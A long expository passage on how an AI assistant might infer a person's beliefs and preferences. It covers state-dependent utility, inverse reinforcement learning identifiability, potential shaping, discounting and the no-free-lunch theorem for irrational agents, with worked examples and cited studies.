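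Plain, unpaid questions are much easier and avoid the distortion from payments, though they give the person less reason to think carefully. Combining a reported belief with a choice can reveal a utility. Tsakas cites a 2008 study in which Adeline Delavande used women's reported chances of getting pregnant and their choice of contraceptive to estimate how much they valued different outcomes. An AI could do the same with remarks its user makes anyway.

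Even a rough answer may be enough. When the AI put the chance of rain at 0.4, it should have ordered umbrellas only if the stallholder's own probability was below about 0.36. If she says rain is "about fifty-fifty", the AI can order ice cream without knowing her exact number. But it has to assume that she is sincere and that she uses the same belief when she decides what to sell.

The decision theorist Robert Nau thinks the search for true probabilities is mostly unnecessary. In a passage that Baccelli quotes, he says that true probability makes sense only as a basic concept that people reveal through "unsubstantiated verbal reports". In *De Finetti was Right* (2001), he defends the older practice of defining subjective probability by the rates at which people will bet money, even though those rates may mix their beliefs with how much they value money. In *Bayesianism without priors, acts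 without consequences* (2005), he adds that Bayes' rule updates these betting rates correctly as long as the person has no interest in the experiment itself and no influence over it.

This agrees with the earlier result that an AI can add evidence to a person's prior without knowing what the prior is. But the substitution rule, which replaces the prior, requires utilities that betting rates do not provide. Mr Smith's rate of 2/3 would lead an AI to treat money as equally valuable to him whether his wife lived or died.

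### Preferences that violate expected utility

Many people do not maximise expected utility, and this can make their beliefs easier to identify. Baccelli shows this with *maxmin expected utility*, a model of cautious choice in which a person has a range of probabilities and judges each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility.

Suppose the woman in the taxi thinks the chance that the bridge is open is between 0.4 and 0.7, and that her utility is proportional to money. She values a bet that pays $100 if the bridge is open at $40, using a 0.4 chance that it is open. She values a bet that pays $100 if the bridge is shut at $30, using a 0.7 chance that it is open and so a 0.3 chance that it is shut. The two bets together guarantee her $100, but her separate values for them add up to $70.

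She has used two different sets of probabilities, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.3), so a rival's factors must satisfy two equations:

0.4 · r₁ + 0.6 · r₂ = 1

0.7 · r₁ + 0.3 · r₂ = 1

The only solution is r₁ = r₂ = 1. Her caution therefore lets observers separate her probabilities from her state-dependent utilities, as Mr Smith's drug did for his, although she has no influence over the bridge. Baccelli uses this to reject the claim by Drèze and Aldo Rustichini that this separation is possible only when the person can influence the state. The proof again assumes that utility does not vary with the act.

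It is less clear what the range from 0.4 to 0.7 represents. The woman's beliefs could be vague, or they could be quite precise and she dislikes uncertainty. Baccelli accepts that choices can mix these attitudes together. Similarly, optimists, who judge each act by the best probability in their range, behave exactly like the people in Drèze's original model, who can influence what happens. Choices alone therefore do not show whether someone is hopeful or thinks she is in control. This matters less for the substitution rule, since the AI needs only her utility.

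According to Tsakas, the problem disappears in some alternatives to expected utility, including a model by Mononen, but persists in others. Even in the maxmin model, it disappears only if the range of probabilities is rich enough to produce as many independent sets as there are states.

Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, obtains a unique set of probabilities for a wider class of preferences by treating the best outcome in each state as equally good and the worst as equally bad. For someone like Mr Smith, who maximises expected utility, this is only a convention. If his best outcome is $100 and his worst is nothing in both states, the convention makes $100 worth the same to him whether his wife lives or dies, which again puts her chance of living at 2/3.

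### Comparing the methods

The drug, the forecasts and the drug trial can discover the separation between beliefs and utilities, because they could show that money is worth more to a person in one state than in another. Ordinary scoring rules and Hill's convention only assume the separation, because they fix in advance how much money is worth in each state. Plain reports differ from both groups because they supply the belief directly and leave only the utility to infer.

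The methods for discovering the separation still depend on assumptions that the person's choices cannot fully test. But the methods make different assumptions, so an AI can compare their answers. If Mr Smith says that his wife has an even chance, and his hypothetical choices also imply an even chance, the rival pair of beliefs and utilities could be correct only if he were wrong or insincere in two separate ways. For most assistants, the most practical option is probably to ask people both what they believe and what they would choose in hypothetical cases.

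| Evidence | Added assumption | Could an AI obtain it? | Discovers or assumes the separation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that affect the state | Utility does not vary with the act, or the observer can account for effort | Yes, from precautions and purchases, but not for settled facts | Discovers |
| Choices with stipulated probabilities | The person adopts the stated probabilities and keeps her values | Easily, by asking | Discovers, if she can set her own beliefs aside |
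| Repeated choices after news | News changes only beliefs, and she expects each signal as often as it occurs | For routine decisions | Discovers |
| Scoring rules | A dollar is worth the same in every state | Easily | Assumes |
| Questions about a proxy | She has no stake in the proxy once she knows the state, and accepts its stated chances | With some effort | Discovers |
| Plain reports | She is sincere and acts on the belief she reports | Easily | Takes the belief as given |
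| Cautious choices that violate expected utility | The observer has the right model, and utility does not vary with the act | Possibly, from many choices | Discovers in some cases |
| Best and worst outcomes in each state | The best are equally good and the worst equally bad | Easily | Assumes |

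## Can inverse reinforcement learning recover both beliefs and rewards?

An observer cannot recover both a person's beliefs and their rewards from behaviour alone, however much of it they observe. They have to add an assumption, most commonly that the person's beliefs are correct. When that assumption is wrong, the observer mistakes a false belief for an unusual preference.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL alongside *dynamic discrete choice*, a branch of economics that developed very similar methods. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used data from 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.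 But trip data alone can't distinguish a driver who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is always jammed from one who dislikes bridges, since both make the same trips.

### A choice made every morning

Suppose a man decides each morning whether to take an umbrella to work. IRL usually describes such choices as a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- States, such as being at home, walking in the rain without an umbrella, or walking in the dry.
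- Actions, such as taking the umbrella or leaving it.
- Transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- A reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s.
- A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

The man's *subjective dynamics* are his beliefs about the transition probabilities. His *policy*, π(a | s), is the probability that he takes action a in state s. An observer can estimate it by counting how often he takes each action in each state.

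Say that carrying the umbrella costs him 1, getting wet costs him 10, and he thinks rain has a probability of 0.2. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where he expects it to lead:

W(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s′) is the value of being in state s′. Most authors write Q for the action value, but W avoids confusion with the AI's probabilities. Since his walk is short, we can set γ to 1. Taking the umbrella is then worth −1, and leaving it is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2.

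People don't always choose the action with the highest value, so most models use a *softmax* rule, which makes better actions more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(W(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(W(s, a′))

The matching value of a state is V(s) = log Σₐ exp(W(s, a)), a smoothed version of the highest action value in that state. The man's two action values differ by 1, so he takes the umbrella on 73% of mornings.

To explain the other 27%, economists assume he always does what is best for him at the time, given passing moods nobody else can see. Many IRL models assume instead that he gets some reward from varying his choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models produce the same policy when their scales match, so records of behaviour can't be used to tell them apart. Neither model includes ordinary errors in planning.

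Now suppose the man thinks rain has a probability of 0.4, and getting wet is a loss of only 5. Leaving the umbrella is still worth −2, and he still takes it on 73% of mornings. The same is true for any probability of rain c if the loss from getting wet is 2/c.

Watching him for longer only gives a more precise estimate of the 73%. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the squared error in an estimated reward can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But this result assumes that the analyst knows the transition probabilities and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

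### Counting the unknowns

The umbrella case is an example of a general result. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives

log[π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = W(s, a) − W(s, a′)

so a complete record of someone's policy reveals only the differences between action values within each state. Rawat and Rust explain that these differences do not determine the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor behind them.

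A count shows how large the shortfall is. Let there be n states with k actions in each. The probabilities of the k actions add up to 1, so the policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n(k − 1) in total. The observer wants to know:

- nk rewards, one for each action in each state
- nk(n − 1) beliefs, because each action in each state has n possible successors whose probabilities add up to 1
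- 1 discount factor

The total number of unknowns is 1 + nk + nk(n − 1) = 1 + n²k. With 10 states and 3 actions, the observer has 20 numbers and 301 unknowns. Rawat and Rust print a slightly higher total, but either way there are far more unknowns than numbers.

Of the 281 missing numbers, 271 are missing because the observer doesn't know the person's beliefs and discount factor. The other 10 would still be missing if the observer knew both.

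Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact description of the rewards that fit. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward produces the observed policy and makes v the person's value function:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

Their theorem assumes that p is known, but the formula works for any p. An observer can therefore attribute any beliefs to the person and still find a reward that fits their behavior perfectly. For example, the observer could suppose that the man with the umbrella is certain it never rains but dislikes going out without an umbrella.

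IRL allows more freedom than Savage rescaling because the observer sees only choices among the options available in the environment, and the reward can depend on the action itself.

### Known beliefs and potential shaping

Suppose the observer somehow learns that the man gives rain a probability of 0.2. This still doesn't determine his reward. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, the reward

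r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s)

leads to the same policy. Researchers call this change *potential shaping*. It works because the new value of every state is V(s) − h(s). Substituting this into the formula for action values gives

W_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [V(s′) − h(s′)] = W(s, a) − h(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, h(s), so the differences between actions stay the same.

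In the umbrella case, let h be −10 for walking in the rain and 0 for everything else. The reward for walking in the rain changes from −10 to −10 − (−10) = 0. The reward for leaving the umbrella at home changes from 0 to 0.2 × (−10) = −2. Under these new rewards, the man doesn't mind getting wet, but he dislikes going out without his umbrella, perhaps because he feels unprepared. He still takes it on 73% of mornings.

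The difference matters once an AI replaces his probability of rain with its own. Taking the umbrella always scores −1, and the table shows the score for leaving it.

| Possible explanation of his behaviour | By his own beliefs | AI puts rain at 0.15 | AI puts rain at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks rain has a 0.2 chance, loses 10 by getting wet | −2 | −1.5, so take it | −0.5, so leave it |
| Thinks rain has a 0.4 chance, loses 5 by getting wet | −2 | −0.75, so leave it | −0.25, so leave it |
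| Thinks rain has a 0.2 chance, loses 2 by going out without an umbrella | −2 | −2, so take it | −2, so take it |

The first and third rows differ only by potential shaping, and they disagree when the AI thinks rain is very unlikely. In general, suppose the AI's own transition probabilities are λ(s′ | s, a). A shaped reward that fits the person's behaviour then gives each action an unwanted bonus of

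γ · Σₛ′ [p(s′ | s, a) − λ(s′ | s, a)] · h(s′)

compared with a reward that the AI could safely use. For leaving the umbrella, the bonus is (0.2 − 0.05) × (−10) = −1.5, which is the gap between −0.5 and −2 in the last column. The bonus does no harm if it is the same for every action in a state. Rawat and Rust cite work by economists showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward that fits.

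The problem comes from averaging over what might happen next. As Cao and colleagues explain, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies under any dynamics if the bonus depends on the state that actually follows. But a person's policy reveals only an average over the states they expect. The −2 in the third row is 0.2 × (−10), so it still contains the man's probability of rain. If an AI treats the −2 as a pure taste, it keeps his belief about rain while trying to replace it.

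The same problem affects robots. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from demonstrations, using a method whose implied reward depended on how the robot's body moved during training. The robot failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. A method that learned the shaping term separately produced a reward that still worked, and the robot developed a new crawling gait. The proof that this method recovers the right reward requires that the outcome of each action is certain and that rewards depend only on states. The second condition excludes, by assumption, the man who dislikes the act of leaving his umbrella at home.

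Economists usually supply the n missing numbers by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. One study of people reading serial fiction, for instance, sets the reward for giving up on the story to zero. The assumption is harder to apply to the man with the umbrella. Once he is out in the rain, he can only keep walking, so the observer would have to know in advance how much he minds getting wet.

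### Assuming that people's beliefs are true

*Rational expectations* is the assumption that people have correct beliefs about what their actions will lead to. It makes those beliefs easy to estimate, because the observer can count how often each action leads to each state. Some newer IRL methods learn directly from records of what happened after each action, without estimating beliefs. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations.

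To see what happens when the assumption is wrong, let p be the person's real beliefs and p̂ the probabilities that the observer assumes. If the observer has the right value for each state, the action values match only if the inferred reward is

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ [p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)] · V(s′)

Suppose the man thinks the probability of rain is 0.2 and counts getting wet as a loss of 10, but it rains on only 5% of mornings. Using the 5% rate, the observer will infer an extra dislike of (0.2 − 0.05) × 10 = 1.5 for going out without an umbrella. An observer who assumes that the man cares only about getting wet will instead infer that he counts it as a loss of 40.

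Either way, the AI calculates that leaving the umbrella is worth −2 on an ordinary morning, so it packs the umbrella. With the man's real reward and the true chance of rain, leaving it would be worth −0.5, and the AI should leave it at home. Whenever an AI assumes that someone's beliefs are true when it infers the reward, and then uses the same true beliefs to choose, it recovers the action values the person started with. The substitution rule then recommends whatever the person already does most often, so the AI can't correct any of their mistakes.

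The formula also shows that the error grows with the stakes. If someone overestimates the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would cost them 1,000, the inferred reward is wrong by 10, which is ten times the cost of carrying an umbrella. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) examines whether a mostly accurate model of how people choose is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. It may not be enough for beliefs about rare disasters. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models are wrong in most applications and examines exactly when each one tolerates errors.

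### Different ways of discounting the future

The discount factor causes a similar problem. Most IRL methods assume *exponential* discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which the weight is 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. Hyperbolic discounters can change their minds as time passes even if they learn nothing new.

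Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has 30. Going home at any point has a reward of 0. With k = 1, someone deciding whether to join values the whole plan at

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

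so joining looks worthwhile. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home. A person who doesn't foresee this buys the membership and never exercises. One who does foresee it never joins.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting and perfect choice will misread a person who buys a gym membership and then goes home without exercising. Under those assumptions, the visit to the gym is worthwhile only if buying the membership is at least as good as doing nothing. The observer therefore concludes that this person doesn't mind paying for memberships and would rather not exercise, when they paid only because they planned to get fit.

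Even an observer who knows how a person discounts future rewards can't always use the inferred reward to plan with a different discount function. Skalse and Abate prove this for nearly every environment with episodes of limited length. If the person and the planner put different relative weights on the next step, for any true reward there is another that produces the same observed behaviour but a different best plan. An AI that tried to help hyperbolic discounters by planning more consistently for them would face this problem however long it watched them.

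### Inferring beliefs when the goal is obvious

Sometimes the observer knows the reward and can try to infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong. Servers want to win the game, so the researchers set the reward at 1 for winning it and 0 for losing it. The states are the possible scores in the game, and the actions are the directions a player can serve. The researchers used the players' choices to estimate how players believed each direction affected their chance of winning. The players served suboptimally, and Anderson and his colleagues argue that distorted beliefs were the cause.

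A simplified example shows how a known reward helps. Suppose that winning the next point would raise a server's chance of winning the game by 0.4, compared with losing the point. She serves wide 60% of the time and down the middle 40% of the time. Let the softmax rule divide action values by 0.02, so that small differences in her chance of winning affect her choices. The two action values then differ by

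0.02 × log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.008

and dividing by 0.4 gives 0.02. She therefore believes that serving wide is 2 percentage points more likely to win the point. If the true figures favour the middle, her belief is wrong, and she isn't serving wide because she enjoys it.

Knowing the reward is not quite enough to recover her beliefs. Each serve leads to one of two scores, so there is one unknown belief for each direction at each score, or nk in total, but her policy again gives only n(k − 1) numbers. In the example, it reveals the difference between her two chances of winning the point but not the chances themselves. The researchers also had to restrict the form players' beliefs could take. One natural restriction would be that a player expects a given serve to work equally well at every score.

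Few everyday decisions have a goal as clear as winning a tennis game. An assistant could still use this method by watching its user do tasks with an obvious goal, such as catching a train, and inferring what she believes about traffic. It could then use those beliefs to interpret her choices on other trips, provided that her beliefs about traffic are the same on those trips.

### Watching the same person in several environments

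A person with fixed rewards will behave differently when the consequences of their actions change. Suppose the man with the umbrella moves to a drier town and correctly revises his probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.05. If his reward for getting wet is −10, leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected reward of −0.5, and he takes it on only 38% of mornings. If he instead dislikes going out without it, he still takes it on 73% of mornings. His behavior after the move therefore distinguishes two explanations that differed only by potential shaping.

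Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an observer sees policies for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, at most one reward fits both, up to an added constant. Seeing policies for two different discount factors can also identify the reward in this way. The environments are sufficiently different if two shaping functions, one for each environment, can change the reward identically for every state and action only when at least one of the functions is constant. With n states and k actions, this condition involves nk equations in 2n unknowns, so it usually holds when actions have varied effects.

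Small differences between environments make the estimates unreliable. If the man had moved somewhere with a 0.19 chance of rain, he would carry an umbrella on 71% of mornings under one explanation and 73% under the other. An observer would need a very long record to tell the two explanations apart.

The theorem also relies on the observer knowing what the person believes in each environment. Suppose the man always thinks rain is twice as likely as it is, and loses only 5 by getting wet. He gives rain a probability of 0.4 in the first town and 0.1 in the second, so leaving the umbrella is worth −2 and −0.5, as before. His umbrella habits in any number of towns would fit both explanations. More environments can determine the reward once the beliefs are known, but they don't reveal a bias that is the same in all of them.

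### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

The remaining approach is to represent both beliefs and rewards with only a few unknown numbers and estimate them all at once. In 2016 Michael Herman and colleagues published a method for estimating rewards and dynamics together. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) is about how to infer people's beliefs about dynamics from their behaviour.

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) extended joint estimation of beliefs and rewards to agents that can't see the whole state of the world. They simulated an animal looking for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and coloured lights give unreliable clues about whether a box contains any. Food adds 1 to the animal's reward, opening a box subtracts 0.3, and each stage of travel subtracts 0.2.

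The researchers made the animal believe that food appeared in the two boxes with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15 per time step, when the real probabilities were 0.15 and 0.10, and that food disappeared twice as fast as it really did. They also made its beliefs about the lights slightly wrong. The method searched for the beliefs and costs that made the animal's actions most likely, and it recovered both.

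This was possible because there were fewer unknowns. The simulated animal had six beliefs and a handful of costs and rewards, and its behaviour varied with how confident it was about each box. Wu and colleagues assumed that it understood the structure of the task and was wrong only about the numbers. The experimenters also saw every clue the animal saw. Because they built the animal to satisfy these assumptions, the method's success doesn't show how well it would work on an animal or person who misunderstood the task itself.

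Later work still needs such assumptions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts with a formula for inferring an agent's goal and its changing beliefs together, but then assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, which leaves only the goal and the actual states to infer. Rawat and Rust say there is still relatively little work on telling whether people choose badly because they have false beliefs or because they can't work out the best option.

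Joint estimation seems most useful to an AI assistant in narrow, repeated tasks where a designer can list the mistakes a user might make. If the list leaves out the user's actual mistake, the method will attribute the effects of that mistake to something else, possibly to what the user wants.

### Predicting people in new situations

Knowing exactly what someone wants is not enough to predict their behaviour in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an observer who sees both an agent's actions and its utility. The agent's beliefs about its choices are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. The paper is about humans predicting AI systems, but its mathematics applies to any agent that uses a model of the world to make choices.

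In the main example, an AI doctor chooses between two treatments whose effects depend partly on blood pressure. It has learned from experience how often patients do well on each treatment. The AI then has to treat people who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen but make different predictions about these new patients.

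| Share of patients who do well | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

The models disagree because only 40% of the original patients naturally had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to treatment if a drug gave them that blood pressure. An observer can work out that the AI expects the second treatment to do somewhere between 40 percentage points worse and 80 points better than the first, but that range is consistent with either choice.

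Bellot and colleagues give exact conditions under which an agent's behaviour lets an observer rule out a choice. Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range of possible choices. If the agent knows only that something about the environment has changed, and not how, no record of its past behaviour can rule out any choice. The same is true if the agent pursues a hidden goal and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the utility they can see.

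These limits are also a problem for policy alignment, even though it seemed to avoid the ambiguity by relying only on the principal's own ranking of the AI's options. IRL uses her choices in familiar conditions, but her ranking of options in a new situation depends on beliefs that those choices may never have revealed. If the doctor in the example were a person and an AI had to choose treatments on her behalf, it couldn't infer from her past decisions which treatment she would want for the new patients, so it would have to ask her.

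## What changes if the person also makes mistakes?

If a person can make mistakes, an observer can attribute any goal to her, even after seeing everything she does and knowing all her beliefs. The results so far mostly assumed that people choose well given their beliefs and values, apart from some random variation. Real people also forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, so an observer has to work out how a person's goals lead to her actions.

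### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this missing piece a *planner*. A planner p is a function that takes a reward R and produces a policy π, so it contains all of a person's rationality and all of her biases. A planner and a reward together explain a policy if

p(R) = π

Suppose the man with the umbrella looks out of the window before he leaves, so he knows whether it is raining. He takes the umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. Three explanations fit this behavior equally well. The obvious one is that he picks the option with the highest reward, under a reward R that subtracts 1 for carrying the umbrella and 10 for getting wet.

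| Explanation | Rain, takes it | Rain, leaves it | Dry, takes it | Dry, leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner with R, picks the highest number | −1 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| Perverse planner with −R, picks the lowest number | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Planner that ignores reward and follows a fixed habit | anything | anything | anything | anything |

All three explanations correctly predict what he does every morning. Under the first, an AI that wanted to help him would hand him the umbrella when it rains. Under the second, he loves getting wet but has always failed to, so the AI would hide the umbrella. Under the third, the AI can't learn what he wants from his behaviour.

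### The no-free-lunch theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that explanations like these always exist. For any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

More data can't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and exactly how the environment works. In the earlier results on inverse reinforcement learning, watching someone in two different environments could identify a reward only because the observer knew she followed the softmax rule.

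An AI's *regret* is the gap between the best result it could have achieved under the person's real reward and the result it gets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the AI does, some possible reward gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. For example, an AI might have to press one of two buttons, one worth 1 and the other −1, with no idea which is which. Pressing the wrong one gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin lowers the average regret to 1, and no other strategy can guarantee less.

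The theorem doesn't show that all these explanations are equally plausible. The probability of a policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where P(p) is the probability that the observer gives to planner p before seeing any behaviour. An observer who thinks perverse planners are very rare can mostly ignore them. The theorem shows only that this opinion has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

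### Does simplicity favour the right goal?

A natural way to choose P(p) is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when several theories fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this isn't enough. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something, and consider three explanations that nobody would accept:

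- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her policy anyway.
- She maximises a reward that pays 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- She minimises the negative of that reward.

A short program can build each of the three bad explanations from her policy. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The three bad explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. This proof works in any programming language that needs little code for a few basic operations, such as changing a sign.

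Changing signs also turns any explanation into its opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as if it were its negative. If p and R explain a policy, so do −p and −R. The two explanations are about equally complex, because a program that picks the lowest number is no longer than one that picks the highest. A standard simplicity prior, which halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, therefore does little to rule out the second explanation.

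These results leave open whether the intended explanation, which people would find reasonable, is as simple as the bad ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex. The intended explanation has to describe each of a person's biases in detail. In one experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended explanation must specify how much of each price was a mistake. The bad explanations don't have to, because under them, everything a person does is equally right or equally wrong.

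The argument for the conjecture has a gap. If people's brains contain something like a goal and a separate process for pursuing it, the shortest program for the policy could already contain the intended planner and reward, even if they are very complex. The bad explanations would then be slightly longer. If brains don't divide so neatly, the shortest program might not contain anything that people would recognise as a goal. Nobody has settled this, but the proof about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it.

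Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the explanation in which the person wants nothing remains among the simplest even if the measure also counts a program's running time. A designer could ban all three bad explanations, but would find it harder to ban mixtures of them, such as one that applies the first in half of all situations and the second in the rest.

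### An odd goal, a false belief or a slip

Armstrong and Mindermann treat false beliefs as part of the planner. The substitution rule needs a finer division, because the AI has to replace the person's beliefs, avoid copying her mistakes and keep her goals. If b stands for her beliefs, her policy is

π = p(b, R)

and the observer has to infer three things from one record of behaviour. Some psychologists already use models of this form. As Rawat and Rust explain, the Bayesian Theory of Mind framework treats people as planners who act on beliefs that may be false.

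A poker hand from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows how the three can be confused. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. The cards alone make that unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Suppose each player has $100 at stake, folding is worth 0, and Bob turns out to have the tens.

| Reading | What Alice wants | Her probability that Bob has the tens | Value of calling to her | Why she calls |
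|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd goal | Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him | 0.9, from his confidence | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 | It is the better option |
| False belief | To win money | 0.05, from the cards | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90 | It is the better option |
| Slip | To win money | 0.9, from his confidence | 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 = −80 | She meant to fold and said the wrong word |

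The first two readings come from Armstrong and Mindermann, and the third, the slip, is added here. Suppose an AI played for Alice and could tell when Bob had the better hand. When he did, the AI should call under the first reading and fold under the other two.

Watching more hands would help, but only with further assumptions. If Alice also called when Bob's winning cards were face up, a false belief about his hand could not explain the call. If she did it every time, random slips would be a very unlikely explanation. But she might still have a systematic bias, and her behaviour alone can't rule out a planner that reliably does the opposite of what she wants.

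*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) separates the process that turns a person's observations into beliefs from the process that turns those beliefs into actions, and allows both to be imperfect. A researcher can then estimate how biased the person's beliefs are by choosing some parts of the model to hold fixed as a standard of good decision-making and learning the others from the person's behaviour.

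### Assumptions about what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want, or what counts as a fairly sensible way to pursue it. Nobody could derive these from behaviour alone. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Most people who saw Alice lose would guess that she had misjudged the hand, because players do that more often than they lose on purpose. But they know this only because they have made similar guesses about other players' goals.

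Normative assumptions give the observer a P(p), so the no-free-lunch theorem no longer applies, but choosing these assumptions is difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Two designers could therefore make different assumptions and infer different goals for the same person.

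Evidence about how a person decides could also help. Suppose Alice were a computer program. If it calculated its chances from the cards and called when it was likely to win, its goal would seem to be money. If it calculated its chances from Bob's behaviour and called when it was likely to lose, its goal would seem to be for Bob to win. An observer would still have to know which parts of the program represented the cards and which represented Bob, and the equivalent parts of a human brain are much harder to identify.

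### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

As with the tennis players, an observer can learn a person's biases from tasks where her goal is obvious, then allow for them in other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated agents that moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, discounted the future hyperbolically, or were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Every agent also had a noisy version.

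One method trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then used the network to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. A second method, which had no known rewards, started with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour. The researchers scored each method by the share of the maximum real reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. Averaged over all the agents, the method with known rewards scored 89.5% and the method without them 86.4%. A network trained on a perfect planner and left unchanged scored 67.0%, and one trained on a noisily rational planner scored 79.7%.

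So learning the biases helped, but using a neural network as the planner made performance worse. The table gives the results for the agent that planned perfectly.

| Method | Share of possible reward | Actions predicted correctly on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from a perfect planner | 88.5% | 63.6% |
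| Planner and rewards learned together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem, since the method that best predicted the agent's actions learned almost nothing about the agent's goals. The exact algorithm predicted so few actions partly because an agent often has several equally good moves.

Each successful method depends on a normative assumption, either that the researchers know what the agent wants in some tasks or that the agent plans fairly well. Both also assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, although Shah and colleagues point out that people may have different biases in different tasks. The network learns false beliefs and bad planning together, so it doesn't identify which of a person's beliefs an AI should replace. For the overconfident agent without noise, whose only fault was a false belief, the network trained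 on known rewards scored 82.1%, while the one trained on a perfect planner scored 87.5%.

### When mistakes reveal more about goals

Mistakes can even make goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which of four possible rewards they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour provided about half of the information needed to identify the reward.

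In a separate test on small random environments, the most informative bias was a form of optimism, which is a bias in belief. In one example, on a grid with a hole in it, a rational agent moved away from the hole whichever of two prizes was bigger. An optimistic agent took the risk and headed for the bigger prize, so its behavior revealed which prize that was.

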